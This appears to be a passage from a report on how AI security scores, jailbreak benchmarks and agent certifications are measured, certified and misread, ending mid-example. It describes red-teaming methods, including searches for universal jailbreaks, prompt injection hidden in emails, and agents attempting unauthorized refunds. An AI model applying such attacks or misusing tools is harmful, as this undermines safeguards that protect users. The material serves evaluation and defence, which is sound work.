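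The five developers often didn't know how people used their benchmarks. One had put a benchmark on Hugging Face and presented it at a conference, but didn't know whether any other developer had adopted it. Benchmark developers who never hear from readers are unlikely to learn when readers misunderstand the score. Only one of the five updated his benchmark regularly. He estimates an expiry date for each dataset he publishes, because published prompts soon end up in AI companies' training data.

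Two of the developers worried about what companies do with good results. One said it was unclear what a good or bad score meant, except that it lets a company say "oh, my product is okay". The other had often found safety benchmarks lacking and feared they could give model developers "a false sense" of safety. For decisions with real consequences, the developers in industry described using internal tests instead of published benchmarks. These tests draw on red teaming, user logs and user feedback.

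Five interviews can show that these concerns exist, but not how common they are. Li and colleagues recruited mainly through their own professional network and social media, and they acknowledge that participants may have wanted to appear competent. The remark about a false sense of safety is one person's worry about other people and does not describe a case in which a score misled someone.

### The people who use benchmarks

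A larger interview study suggests that many professionals already distrust scores as a basis for decisions. In September 2024, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues interviewed 19 people in the United States who had used benchmarks at work or decided against using them (*More than Marketing?*, 2024). Eight worked in research, eight in product roles and three in policy.

All three groups found benchmarks useful for comparing models. For academic researchers, a better score was often enough, and one team lead said that a paper whose method doesn't beat the benchmark won't get published. People in product and policy roles wanted more evidence than a good score before a model was released, although a bad score could be enough to stop the release. One engineer compared a benchmark score to body weight, which is useful for tracking one person from week to week but a poor way to compare two people's health.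 A policy researcher said that relative comparisons were "doable" but that assessing a model's absolute risk was much harder. These practitioners distinguished a guidance metric from assurance, though they used neither term.

This is evidence against the view that professionals are generally misled by scores, but it has limits. Hardy and colleagues chose some participants for their expertise and found others through recommendations or posts on LinkedIn and X, so the sample probably over-represents people with strong opinions about benchmarks. A purchasing manager who sees one security score on a sales page may read it differently. The interviews also covered AI benchmarks in general, with few questions specific to security. And some people evidently do call a model ready to launch because of a benchmark, since one research scientist reported feeling "very nervous" when this happens.

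### Certification labels for AI

Scharowski et al. (2023), in *Certification labels for trustworthy AI*, measured how a certification label affects people's trust in AI. They surveyed 302 people, chosen to match the Swiss population by age and gender. Each participant rated their trust in two hypothetical uses of AI, one with high stakes, such as hiring, and one with low stakes, such as recommending music. Participants then rated both again, assuming the systems had earned a real label that companies receive after independent auditors check 35 criteria. On a scale from 0 to 100, average trust rose from 49.4 to 58.5 for high stakes and from 66.7 to 73.3 for low stakes.

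These increases don't show that anyone misread the label, since it is sensible to trust a product more after learning that independent auditors approved it. The survey also had no control group, and people who answer the same question before and after a label is introduced may guess what the researchers expect. Some interviewees did warn that people could read too much into a label, and that one without accuracy figures could lead to "blind trust".

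de Almeida, Glaum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Black Boxes*, avoided the problem of repeated questions by assigning people at random to see a label or not. In their first experiment, with 128 participants, a certification label raised trust in the competence of a fictional hiring system by 0.95 points on a seven-point scale. In their third, with 846 participants from a representative UK sample, labels raised it by 0.77 points across high- and low-stakes uses. That study also found that people who had seen a labeled system trusted an unlabeled one less. A vendor that publishes a careful report without a badge could therefore lose customers to one that displays a badge.

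The second experiment, with 232 participants, compared a plain label with one that also listed seven principles of trustworthy AI. The longer label raised trust in the system's competence by a further 0.55 points. The list showed what the assessors had considered but not how well the system performed. Readers might likewise trust an evaluation report more because it looks thorough, regardless of its results.

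*In seal we trust?* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024) found that seals generally did not change people's trust in an AI system, though trust did rise among those who trusted the institution that issued the seal. The issuer matters for security scores because developers often issue their own. In the survey by Scharowski et al., 5% of answers named a company as the right body to award a label, while 86% named a government or non-governmental organization. A vendor's own Pass label may therefore have less effect than the labels in these experiments, which gives vendors a reason to display the name of a trusted tester, as NEC does with NIST.

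### Traffic-light labels on connected devices

The labels in those studies were either present or absent, whereas a security score has degrees. In *The Impact of AI Trustworthiness Labels on the Perception of AI Products*, Pfeuffer (2026) showed 100 people in Germany and Austria fictional smart fridges and voice assistants with a red, yellow or green label, or none. Pfeuffer told them that the color reflected how far a product met seven European criteria for trustworthy AI, but not how the criteria combined into a color or where the thresholds lay. There were no actual thresholds, because Pfeuffer assigned the colors to the products at random.

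Trust, acceptance and willingness to use a product rose as labels went from red to green, and participants put a higher price on products with better labels. They rated unlabeled products about the same as yellow ones. People who reported knowing more about AI responded more strongly to the colors, so this knowledge did not make them skeptical of a label with no stated method. *Instilling (Dis-)Trust in AI Products*, an earlier experiment by the same researcher, found similar effects for labels about data security and privacy, which are closer to the subject of a security score.

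Pfeuffer's participants had little besides the color to go on, so relying on it was a reasonable guess. A company buying an AI agent can ask for the test report or run its own trial. But someone choosing an agent skill from a directory is more like those participants, especially if a label such as SkillTester's appears without its threshold.

### The browser padlock

The padlock icon in a web browser is a clear example of a narrow security claim that people take for a broad one. It means that the browser's connection to a website is encrypted, so others cannot read or alter the data on the way, but a fraudulent shop can have an encrypted connection too.

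von Zezschwitz, Chen and Stark (2022), in *It builds trust with the customers*, surveyed 1,880 US users of Google's Chrome browser and asked what the padlock meant. Only 11% chose connection security and nothing else. Another 59% chose it along with other promises, and 30% chose only other promises. The researchers, who work at Google, count everyone outside the 11% as having a misconception. That may be slightly harsh, because one of the extra options was "the website is secure", which some people could have meant loosely. But half of all participants thought the padlock meant it was safe to enter data on the site. Carroll, in *Do you know what the padlock icon on your web browser means?*, reports an even lower figure from UK research, in which 5% of adults understood the icon.

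The survey also tested whether the padlock affects decisions. Each participant saw a picture of an unfamiliar online shop with the padlock, a neutral settings icon or no icon, chosen at random. With the padlock, 74% said they would probably continue with their order, compared with 53% with the settings icon and 50% with no icon. Among participants who mentioned the padlock when explaining their judgement, 88% of those with a misconception about it found the shop trustworthy, compared with 75% of those who understood it.

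Von Zezschwitz and colleagues caution that a survey may make people think about the padlock more than they would while shopping. The behavioral studies they cite had mixed results. In one, more people clicked on phishing links or entered passwords on fake sites when the browser showed signs of a secure connection. In another, every participant in a simulated banking task entered a password even after the researchers removed those signs.

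Like an attack success rate, the padlock can be accurate about something narrower than what the reader wants to know. But millions of people see the padlock every day with no explanation, while a security score usually comes with some text and has a more specialised audience. The study shows that this kind of confusion can occur and affect decisions, but it can't be used to predict how many buyers of AI systems would make the same mistake.

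### Whether disclaimers help

More precise information doesn't necessarily correct the misunderstanding. After their first judgement, the participants in the padlock survey saw Chrome's information panel, which confirmed that the connection was secure. They became more willing to continue with the order, although the panel contained no evidence about the shop's honesty. It also contained no warning that a secure connection doesn't show whether a shop is honest, so the result does not show that an explicit statement of limits would fail.

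*The Transparency Trap* (Todkar, 2026), a small exploratory study by a secondary-school student, tested explicit warnings. Fifty-two people gave 378 ratings of short texts about finance, medicine and AI. Some texts had no disclaimer, and others had one in small type, in bold or in a banner at the top. Placement made no significant difference to how much participants said the disclaimer had influenced them. But they rated its influence at 3.12 out of 5 even when there was no disclaimer, compared with 3.23 to 3.40 when there was one, so the question can't have measured influence very well. One participant's comment may be more useful than the averages. They said the disclaimer made the AI seem aware of its limitations, which increased their confidence in the information.

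MLCommons treats this as a problem developers can test for. *AILuminate* (2025), which describes a later version of its benchmark, lists showing grades without any uncertainty as a risk to manage. One proposed remedy is to keep improving the disclaimers "until users can express knowledge of the limitations". Testing what users understand is a much better standard than checking that a disclaimer exists. But a buyer could recite the limitations correctly and still deploy a system in a setting the test never covered, so an experiment should also measure the decisions buyers make.

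### An experiment on security scores

Suppose researchers ask people who approve software purchases to consider an assistant that answers customers' emails. In a test, 3 of 600 attacks on the assistant succeeded. Each buyer sees this result in one of three versions, chosen at random.

| Version | What the buyer sees |
|---|---|
| Number | Security score: 99.5% |
| Label | Security test: Pass |
| Number with limits | 3 of 600 attacks succeeded (95% interval: 0.1% to 1.5%). The attackers did not adapt to the defences. The test did not include access to payments. |

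Half the buyers in each group plan to use the assistant as tested, to draft replies. The other half want to connect it to a refund system. All of them choose whether to deploy it now, deploy it with human approval of every action, ask for more tests or reject it. If D is the share who deploy it now, the main outcome is the gap

G = D(tested use) − D(untested use)

Refunds are riskier than drafts, so every version would probably show some gap between the two shares, and the researchers would compare its size across versions. If buyers read a Pass label as a certificate for any use, the gap should be smaller with the label than with the statement of limits. If the statement lowers both shares equally, it has only made buyers more cautious in general. If it raises both, it may have worked as a sign of honesty, as it did for Todkar's participant.

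Detecting a 15-point difference in G between two versions, with 80% power and a 5% significance level, would take about 350 buyers in each of the six groups, or 2,100 in all. Recruiting that many real buyers would be expensive. The study could use fewer if each buyer judged both uses, though seeing the two uses together might alert buyers to how they differ.

Participants making hypothetical choices also lose nothing by choosing badly. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) criticise the common practice of measuring trust through overall ratings, separately from evidence of how well a system performs. They instead gave incentives to a representative UK sample of 418 people, who evaluated 15 cases with an AI system that classifies skin lesions. A study of security scores could similarly pay buyers according to how their choices turn out in a simulated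 deployment. It should also include people who build or test AI systems, since the interviews by Hardy and colleagues suggest that such people would be harder to mislead.

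## What certification adds, and where certificates have failed

A buyer who distrusts a vendor's test score might ask for a certificate instead. A certificate can offer several things a score lacks, but each depends on how people run the scheme.

An independent decision is worth less if the assessor needs the vendor's fee again next year. Fixed requirements stop a vendor from choosing a pass mark after seeing the results, but they help only if they address the danger the buyer is worried about. A defined scope lets the buyer check that the certified product is the one on sale. Retesting catches changes if it happens often enough. The threat of losing the certificate gives the vendor a reason to keep meeting the requirements, if the certifying body looks for violations and is willing to lose a customer.

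Accreditors try to ensure some of this through rules. India's accreditation board, NABCB, uses its *Checklist for Document Review Report for AIMS 42006* (2026) to review bodies that certify AI management systems. Each body must have a legally enforceable agreement with every client and keep the authority to refuse, suspend or narrow a certificate.

### AIUC-1's controls and tests

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a startup, launched AIUC-1, a certification scheme for AI agents, in 2025. The scheme deals directly with attacks such as prompt injection. Descriptions of it usually mention more than 50 controls. AIUC's *Response to Consultation*, sent to the Financial Stability Board in July 2026, includes that month's version of the standard, which has 51 active requirements, each with more detailed controls under it.

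Some requirements concern paperwork, such as a plan for handling a data breach. Others call for attacks on the agent. Requirement B001 covers adversarial testing at least every quarter, including attempted jailbreaks and prompt injections. Under D004, outside experts test at least every three months whether the agent uses its tools for unauthorized actions. Neither requirement sets a maximum attack success rate. A buyer who knows only that an agent is certified can infer that testers attacked it, but has to ask for the report to learn how many attacks succeeded.

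At least five of the 51 requirements are optional, including those on flagging risky outputs for human review and on letting users intervene. One of AIUC's examples is an agent that attempts an unauthorized refund. The vendor can guard against this with approved tools, transaction limits and logs, while human approval of sensitive actions is a supplemental control. Human approval could be the most important control for a retailer that wants to connect an email assistant to its refund system, but the certificate alone doesn't show whether the vendor adopted it.

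Fin, a company that sells a customer service agent, says in *AIUC-1 Certification* that the certificate is valid for 12 months and depends on technical tests at least every three months. In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, Zeltser advises buyers to ask for the latest quarterly results because the certificate reflects only the annual audit.

Even quarterly tests can miss a lot when a product changes as often as Claude Code does. The standard partly addresses this by requiring vendors to test significant changes themselves before release. AIUC also recommends that financial institutions reassess an agent whenever its model, system prompt, tools or permissions change. That would suit fast-changing software better than a fixed schedule.

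### Who tests and who profits

AIUC writes the requirements, accredits the auditors, runs the technical tests and issues the certificate after reviewing the evidence. The vendor picks an auditor, which examines the controls and writes a report. Schellman, the first accredited auditor, says it acts only as an independent assessor. But it also says that AIUC's team helps the client fix gaps before the tests begin, so AIUC may judge controls that its own staff helped design.

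AIUC also sells insurance for certified agents. Zeltser compares this arrangement to the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, which collected fees from the companies they rated. AIUC's founders reply that the insurance gives them a reason to be strict, because AIUC would bear losses on the agents it certifies. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* makes a similar argument for insurance in general, proposing that governments require AI developers to carry liability insurance so that insurers risk their own capital on their assessments.

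The founders' reply holds only if AIUC bears the losses. Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained*, a blog post from a security vendor, reports that AIUC earns a commission on a partner insurer's business and does not carry the full risk. If so, AIUC could earn commission from each new certificate while the partner paid much of the cost of a bad one. The partner would then have its own reason to insist on strict tests.

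AIUC discloses its "commercial interest in the adoption of third-party assurance" and warns that relying on a few assurance providers can create false confidence across many institutions at once. All of this means that a buyer has to trust AIUC at almost every step, though it doesn't show that AIUC has certified an agent that didn't deserve it.

### ISO/IEC 42001 certifies a management system

An accredited certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for AI management systems, has stronger outside supervision than an AIUC-1 certificate. Certifying bodies must meet a separate standard, *ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (iTeh Standards, 2025). The ANSI National Accreditation Board in the United States accredits Schellman to certify companies under ISO/IEC 42001, whereas AIUC itself accredits Schellman for AIUC-1.

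But the two certificates cover different things. A management system consists of the policies, responsibilities and procedures an organization uses to handle its risks. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, describes its certificate accurately in its *ISO 42001 FAQs*, which say that a third party has confirmed that it is "taking proactive steps to manage risks and opportunities". The certificate covers only the services listed on it.

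A company could satisfy ISO/IEC 42001 and still sell a chatbot that many attacks can break, as long as it had assessed the risk and decided how to deal with it. A buyer who wants to know whether an attacker can hijack a particular agent would learn more from an AIUC-1 report, despite AIUC's conflicts of interest. Zeltser recommends checking for both certificates.

### FAR.AI's pass mark

A test score can also support a pass or fail decision without a certificate. In July 2026, the research organization FAR.AI published a leaderboard that measures how much an attacker would have to spend. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) looked for universal jailbreaks, which they define as attacks that work on at least 75% of the harmful requests in one of five fields: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats.

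The team assembled 1,000 attacks at random from known techniques, and an experienced red-teamer designed 500 more. The team first tried each attack on eight requests per field. If an attack worked on at least half of them, the team tried it on 24 new requests, and if it again worked on at least half, on the full set of 72.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert attacks | Average cost of finding one at random |
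|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | about $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | about $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | none found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | none found |

A regulator could not learn from an average attack success rate that someone with $58 could probably find a reliable way past a model's safeguards. The costs assume an attacker who has FAR.AI's tools, so they are more useful for comparing models than as actual prices. The team tested the models under nearly identical conditions. It first screened the two strongest models at a lower reasoning setting and allowed some models longer answers, but it does not think these differences affected the comparison. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have released newer models since July, so the table describes older products.

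FAR.AI also defines a Minimal Standard for Safeguards, which requires that no known or easily found jailbreak of the tested kinds can reliably obtain usable help with these dangers from the model. Timm and colleagues argue that a model that fails lacks defences other companies have already published and deployed, and they state that meeting the standard "does not guarantee a secure model". This is a good use of a threshold, because a reproducible jailbreak proves far more than a test that finds none.

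The two clean results do not rule out successful attacks. With no successes among 1,000 random attacks, the 95% upper confidence bound on the share of attacks that work is about 0.3%. FAR.AI estimates that its techniques allow more than 100 million combinations, so about 300,000 of them could work. The test also leaves out adaptive attackers and covers only chat, not agents that use tools.

Scoring errors add to the uncertainty. In a check of 600 responses against human labels, FAR.AI's automated scorer missed 23.6% of the successful attacks and wrongly flagged 2.3% of the unsuccessful ones. If those rates held throughout, an attack that really worked on 90% of requests would have an expected score of

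0.764 × 0.9 + 0.023 × 0.1 ≈ 69%

and would probably fall short of the 75% threshold. Timm and colleagues acknowledge that they may have missed some jailbreaks, but argue that this does not affect the ranking. That is convincing for a difference as large as 63 against 0. It is less reassuring for anyone who wants to rely on the 0.

FAR.AI publishes failures, which gives it one advantage over a certification scheme. Buyers rarely hear about a vendor that applied for a certificate and didn't get one.

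### The MLCommons jailbreak benchmark

MLCommons, the consortium behind AILuminate, released a jailbreak test with more formal rules in October 2026. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, tested eight models that anyone can download. They used 264 prompts, 24 for each of 11 types of harm, and gave them to every model both in plain form and with known jailbreak techniques applied. The main result is the Resilience Gap:

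RG = share of safe responses to plain prompts − share of safe responses under attack

Under attack, the average rate of unsafe responses rose from 11.08% to 18.65%, a gap of 7.57 percentage points. The three smaller models had an average gap of about 21 points, which implies that the five larger ones had almost none on average. Three of the larger models gave fewer unsafe responses under attack. They may have been robust, or they may have misunderstood the altered prompts or refused anything that looked like a jailbreak.

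A small gap between a model's rates of unsafe answers with and without an attack would make a poor pass mark by itself. A model that answers 30% of prompts unsafely in both conditions has a gap of zero. A model that goes from 1% to 5% under attack has a gap of four points, although it is much safer in both conditions. Maple and colleagues recommend looking at baseline safety, resilience and general capability together, since a model that does nothing is trivially safe.

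The team calibrated its scorer, a group of language models, against human judgments. This is better than using an unchecked scorer, but a validated scorer can still be inaccurate. This one tended to mark safe responses as unsafe, while FAR.AI's scorer more often marked unsafe responses as safe. The team also left one of the 12 attacks out of its analysis because of a limitation of the scorer.

MLCommons keeps the exact attacks secret so that developers cannot tune their models to them and criminals cannot copy them. Authorized auditors and trusted researchers can review the evidence under controlled conditions. The public can read the published requirements behind a certificate, but it cannot look up the exact attacks used in the benchmark. MLCommons also consults industry partners before deciding what to publish, and some of the paper's authors work at AI developers, including Google DeepMind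 and Microsoft. The benchmark grades models relative to one another, so a good grade does not establish that a model is safe enough for a particular use.

### Web trust seals

Certificates have a longer history on the web, where shops and other sites display seals from privacy organizations. Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, tested whether certified sites deserved more trust than others. Edelman measured trustworthiness using data from SiteAdvisor, a company whose automated systems visited websites, signed up with single-use email addresses to count the resulting junk mail, and installed downloads to look for spyware. Edelman discloses being on SiteAdvisor's advisory board.

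For a seal to be good news about a site, trustworthy sites must be more likely to have one than untrustworthy sites:

P(seal | trustworthy) > P(seal | untrustworthy)

The best-known seal, from TRUSTe, failed this test. Edelman's *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness*, an earlier account of the research, reports that 5.4% of TRUSTe-certified sites were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of the other sites in a sample of more than 500,000. Most certified sites were trustworthy, but the seal should have made visitors slightly more suspicious.

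Edelman explains this through adverse selection, in which the sites with the most to hide have the most to gain from a seal. TRUSTe charged the sites it certified and relied heavily on their own statements and on user complaints. It had reportedly revoked only two certificates in ten years. None of the 3,416 complaints since January 2003 led it to require a change at a member site. BBBOnline, a competitor with somewhat stricter requirements, issued a seal of positive but limited value, so seals are not inherently flawed.

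TRUSTe (2006) disputed the findings, saying that about 12% of applicants failed to earn certification and that every certified site had to make changes first. Both claims are compatible with Edelman's findings, because a bad site can improve and still be worse than average. A better objection is that SiteAdvisor did not test compliance with TRUSTe's rules. A site could send its users hundreds of emails a week and still qualify for the seal. Edelman thought users took the seal as a general sign of good business practice, so some of the harm may have come from users reading an accurate but narrow seal too broadly.

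### The ROCA flaw in certified chips

Strict technical certification can fail too. *The Return of Coppersmith's Attack* (Nemec, Sys and colleagues, 2017) describes a flaw known as ROCA in security chips made by Infineon. Governments and companies used these chips in identity cards, laptops and login tokens. The affected products included devices certified under Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating security products, and under the US government's standard for cryptographic modules.

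The chips generated keys for RSA, an encryption method that relies on how hard it is to find two secret prime numbers from their product. Infineon's software chose primes with a hidden pattern, which let an attacker work out the private key from the public one. The researchers estimated that breaking a common 2,048-bit key would cost at most about $40,000. Estonia had to suspend the digital certificates on roughly 750,000 identity cards.

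The flaw had been present in certified devices since at least 2012. Evaluators acting in good faith can follow a demanding procedure and still miss the one flaw an attacker needs, if the procedure wasn't designed to find it.

### The dispute over Delve's compliance reports

A dispute in 2026 concerned whether some audits were real. Delve, a startup founded in 2023, offered to help companies get compliance reports such as SOC 2 faster. In *Delve*, the anonymous author deepdelver (2026) accused the startup of producing fake evidence, writing auditors' conclusions for them, and skipping major requirements while telling clients they were fully compliant. The author also alleged that the auditors were "certification mills" that approved reports without proper review.

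Hills, writing for the news site Villpress, described the allegations as serious but still contested. Y Combinator, the startup program that had backed Delve, asked the company to leave. Y Combinator's chief executive, Garry Tan, attributed the decision to a breakdown of trust, which does not establish that any particular report was false. If the allegations are true, buyers received documents that looked like independent opinions but came from the company selling compliance. A buyer cannot rule this out by reading the report, but can check who the auditor is and ask what evidence the auditor examined.

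### Mathematical certificates

Certificates from randomized smoothing and similar methods rest on a proof, so they need no auditor, but they are still easy to misread. In *Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security*, Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) argue that these certificates may be closer to security theater than to security if users don't understand the details.

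A certificate guarantees that small changes to an input won't change the model's answer, but the answer may still be wrong. If an attacker has already altered a photograph of a stop sign so that a classifier reads it as a speed limit sign, the altered photograph can also receive a certificate. That certificate guarantees that further small changes won't change the wrong answer. Cullen and colleagues conclude that a certificate does not show whether someone has tampered with the input.

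They give the extreme example of a classifier that ignores its input and names the same category 75% of the time. With two categories and noise of σ = 0.5, the formula for randomized smoothing gives every input a certified radius of

(0.5/2) × (Φ⁻¹(0.75) − Φ⁻¹(0.25)) ≈ 0.34

even though the classifier is useless. Certificates can also help attackers by showing them where not to look for a successful alteration. The paper therefore recommends sharing them only with people who have trusted access to the model.

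A certificate mathematically guarantees that the model's answer will stay correct if the original input was clean, the model classified it correctly, and the attacker can make only small changes of the certified kind. But a company may see the word "certified" and decide that it needs no other defences, even though simply rotating an image may fall outside the guarantee.

### Reading a certificate beyond its scope

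Buyers can misread certificates for AI agents in the same way. For AIUC-1, BSI, the British standards body, audits governance, policies and operational controls, while AIUC runs the tests that attack the agent. BSI promotes the certification on its website as "credible, independent evidence" that supports confidence in AI agents. A buyer who recognizes BSI's name might assume that BSI ran the attack tests too.

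AIUC itself asked the Financial Stability Board not to treat certification as a synonym for assurance. It proposed telling banks that a provider's certificates "do not by themselves demonstrate" that the controls work for a bank's own use of the agent. If the retailer followed this advice, it would retest the certified email assistant with the refund system connected and decide for itself whether the remaining risk was acceptable.

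## How an evaluation report should state its limits

A retailer that retests its email assistant with the refund system connected will have its own security score. The staff who decide whether to deploy the assistant may not have seen the test, so the report has to state what the score covers. Several organizations have published conventions for such reports, but very few are legally binding.

### Which reporting rules are binding

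The European Union comes closest to a binding rule. Its AI Act imposes legal duties on companies that provide the most capable general-purpose AI models, and a 2025 code of practice gives those companies one way to show that they comply. Signing is voluntary, but a company that signs the code's safety and security chapter promises to send the EU's AI Office a report on each such model before releasing it. In the report, the company must justify its view that the risks are acceptable and describe the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold.

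The code also requires the model evaluations behind the report to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility, as NAAIMES notes in its best-practice document, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). External validity means that test results carry over to real conditions. Few published attack scores could meet that requirement. But the reports go to the regulator, and the code calls for public summaries only as far as they help to deal with serious risks. The code generally doesn't apply to a company that builds an email assistant on someone else's model.

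The other conventions are voluntary guidance, drafts or proposals. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, NIST announced a draft guide, AI 800-2, on January 30, 2026, and asked for comments by March 31. The draft covers choosing benchmarks, running them, and analyzing and reporting the results. NAAIMES still linked to that draft in July. A list of NIST updates showed no final version in early December, but it also omits the January draft, so it is weak evidence that the guide had not been finalized.

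In 2025, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues proposed STREAM, a reporting standard for the documents that developers publish with new models. Its first version covers tests of chemical and biological capabilities and includes a three-page template. Kaur proposed a template with 22 fields for red-team tests that found no failures.

The convention closest to attack scores comes from the Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization (AMTSO), an industry body. AMTSO's *Guidelines for Testing of Agentic Security Products* (2026) cover products that claim to protect AI agents. They are still a draft for review (version 0.1, dated June 18). The contributors come from testing laboratories and vendors such as F-Secure and Avira, so some may be writing rules for tests of their own products.

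A security report needs eleven items, and the table shows how far AMTSO's draft and Kaur's template ask for each.

| Item | AMTSO's draft | Kaur's template |
|---|---|---|
| System version and configuration | Yes | Only the model |
| Threat model | Partly, through categories of attack | Yes |
| Trial unit | Partly, through the number of scenarios | Yes |
| Exact counts | Number of scenarios and results in each category | Yes |
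| Scorer and its error rate | Definitions of each outcome, but no error rate | No |
| Confidence interval | Error margins, outside the minimum list | Yes, two kinds |
| Effort by adaptive attackers | No | Partly, through the type of attack and its success on reference models |
| Attacks the test left out | Yes | Partly |
| Who paid and who chose the tests | Only who chose | No |
| Expiry conditions | No | No |
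| Decision the score may inform | No | Partly, as the strongest claim the data support |

The gaps reflect different purposes. Kaur wants to know how much a clean result should change someone's mind, while AMTSO wants fair tests of competing products. An evaluator could combine the two approaches, but would still need to add the scorer's error rate, the source of funding and the conditions under which the result expires.

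### Counts missing from nine disclosures

Developers don't yet publish some of the simplest items. In a preliminary review of nine public documents about leading AI models, including the Claude 2 model card, Kaur found only one measured rate of harmful behavior that came with exact numbers of failures and trials. None of the nine reported how strongly results from related prompts were correlated.

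A percentage without its counts doesn't show how precise the estimate is. A 5% attack success rate could be 1 success in 20 attempts, with a 95% interval of 0.1% to 24.9%, or 50 in 1,000, with an interval of 3.7% to 6.5%. The developer already has the counts, so publishing them requires no further testing.

Nine documents are a small sample, and the Claude 2 card dates from 2023, so the review may not describe current practice well. Anthropic's announcement about Claude Code did give the number of scenarios, runs and successes. Kaur plans to publish the full audit separately.

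### The system and the attacker

The report should first identify the system tested, including the model, the software version, the system prompt, the tools, the permissions and any filters. Otherwise readers may assume the score applies to the current version of the product. Claude Code, for instance, had a newer version within weeks of its test. The configuration matters as much as the version, since an assistant that can only read email is a different target from one that can issue refunds.

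Research papers often omit these details too. *SoK* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 44 security evaluations of multi-agent systems, in which several AI agents exchange messages or delegate work to one another. Only 32 gave information about the models, and 18 gave the exact number of agents.

If the system has several layers of defence, the report should also show which layer stopped the attacks. AMTSO advises testers to record a model's own refusals separately from what the security product blocks. It normally accepts a test case as valid only if the attack can succeed with the product switched off. By that rule, hardly any of the 72 Claude Code scenarios were valid tests of auto mode, because the models almost always resisted the attacks without it. AMTSO makes an exception for tests that deliberately measure the product and the model's refusals together. A report on such a test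 should credit the result to the combination.

An evaluation report must state its threat model so that readers know whose attacks the system resisted. Otherwise, they might assume that a system that resisted attacks emailed by a stranger would also resist a dishonest employee. Yang and colleagues distinguish four starting positions for an attacker in a multi-agent system: controlling outside content, using an ordinary account, controlling one of the agents, or controlling shared infrastructure. Attackers in the same position can still have different powers, so the report must also describe what the attacker could read and change.

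### What the tester counted

An attack success rate needs a unit, such as per run or per message. Suppose a tester runs a multi-agent system ten times and sends 20 malicious messages in each run. Exactly one message succeeds in each of six runs, and none succeed in the other four. The rate is 60% per run and 3% per message, and a vendor could truthfully advertise either.

Yang and colleagues found that 13 of the 44 evaluations calculated an attack success rate, but with different units and definitions of success. They recommend using names such as "per-run ASR" and "per-message ASR" and defining the event that counted. Even then, a single rate for the whole system doesn't distinguish an attack that failed immediately from one that spread through several agents before something blocked it. If the vendor claims its product stops attacks from spreading, the report needs a count for each stage.

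The counts should include attempts with no clear result. Suppose that out of 100 attacks, 5 succeed, 60 fail and 35 are inconclusive because of software crashes or incomplete logs. The attack success rate is 5% if the tester treats the inconclusive attempts as failures, 7.7% if they are dropped, and 40% in the worst case, where all of them succeeded. AMTSO lists "inconclusive" as a separate outcome, and does the same for attacks that a product detected but did not prevent. It also suggests grading test cases from low to critical severity by published criteria, so that a leaked password and a rude reply don't count equally in a single percentage.

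A result of "no successful attacks" may mean only that the scorer detected none, though readers will naturally take it to mean that none succeeded. NAAIMES recommends checking automated scorers against human judgments on a representative sample, and Goh and colleagues likewise advise organizations to "evaluate the evaluator". A report should state the share of successful attacks that the scorer missed and the share of failed attacks that it wrongly flagged as successful. Both figures should be measured on the system being tested, since a scorer's accuracy can change from one system to another.

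A confidence interval stops readers from treating the measured rate as exact. Kaur asks for an exact interval from the raw counts and a second interval that accounts for similarity between prompts. The letter m in the template is easy to misread, because one row uses it for the number of responses per prompt, while elsewhere in the paper it means the number of prompts per family. An interval accounts only for sampling error, so it doesn't correct for a poor scorer or an unrealistic threat model.

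### What the attackers tried and who chose the tests

The report should state how many hours the attackers spent, how many attempts they made, whether they knew how the defence worked, and whether they could change their attacks after a failure. If several people or automated attackers each started from scratch, it should also give the number of independent campaigns. These details help readers judge whether the system withstood a determined opponent or only a fixed list of attacks.

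AMTSO wants testers to disclose what they didn't test and where the results may not generalize. Goh and colleagues have a useful sentence for reporting a clean result, "A perfect score does not imply zero risk." That is true of every system, so the report should also list the specific gaps. If it includes "We did not test attachments", the retailer knows what to check before turning attachments on.

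For harms too rare for any feasible benchmark, Kaur's template asks developers to declare this openly and name the other evidence they rely on.

A report should state who paid for a test and who chose its scenarios. Anthropic paid for the Claude Code test but had no access to the scenarios, and readers need both facts to judge it. AMTSO asks testers to disclose where scenarios came from and to avoid giving one vendor's contributions too much weight. Without this disclosure, the word "independent" may suggest that the vendor had no influence at all. A report should also disclose whether the vendor could block publication or ask for another attempt after a poor result.

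Kaur recommends that developers register their harm categories, sampling plan and decision criteria before testing. This prevents a vendor from running several tests and publishing only the most flattering result. NAAIMES advises evaluators to record any change to the procedure, the reason for it and its effect on the results.

### When a score expires

If a report gives no expiry date for a score, people may keep using the score after the system has changed. The report can set a date and list events that would invalidate the score sooner, such as a new model, a rewritten system prompt or an extra tool. The list should also include the publication of a successful attack, even if the product hasn't changed.

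Version numbers don't capture every change. *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) points out that agents with persistent memory can carry malicious content from one session into later ones. An assistant could therefore become less secure without a software update. The studies cited in the paper don't establish how often this happens in real products. A tester can still state whether the assistant's memory was empty at the start of the test and recommend another test after several months of use.

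Finally, the report should state which decision the score may inform. *Corporate Compliance Insights*, a trade publication, argues that organizations should ask whether an evaluation gave them the information they needed, rather than merely aim to show that a system passed. It also reports a warning from another NIST draft that a measure can stop being a good one once it becomes a target. A score that helped a team choose between two system prompts may not help it decide whether to connect a payment system. Goh and colleagues note that a security score also does not measure usefulness.

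### A worked limits statement

Suppose an outside laboratory tests version 3.1 of the email assistant in 60 scenarios, each with an email that contains hidden instructions. The laboratory runs every scenario five times and counts the attack as successful if it works in any of the five runs. Attacks succeed in two scenarios. One works in all five runs and leaks customer data, and the other works in two runs and produces a rude reply.

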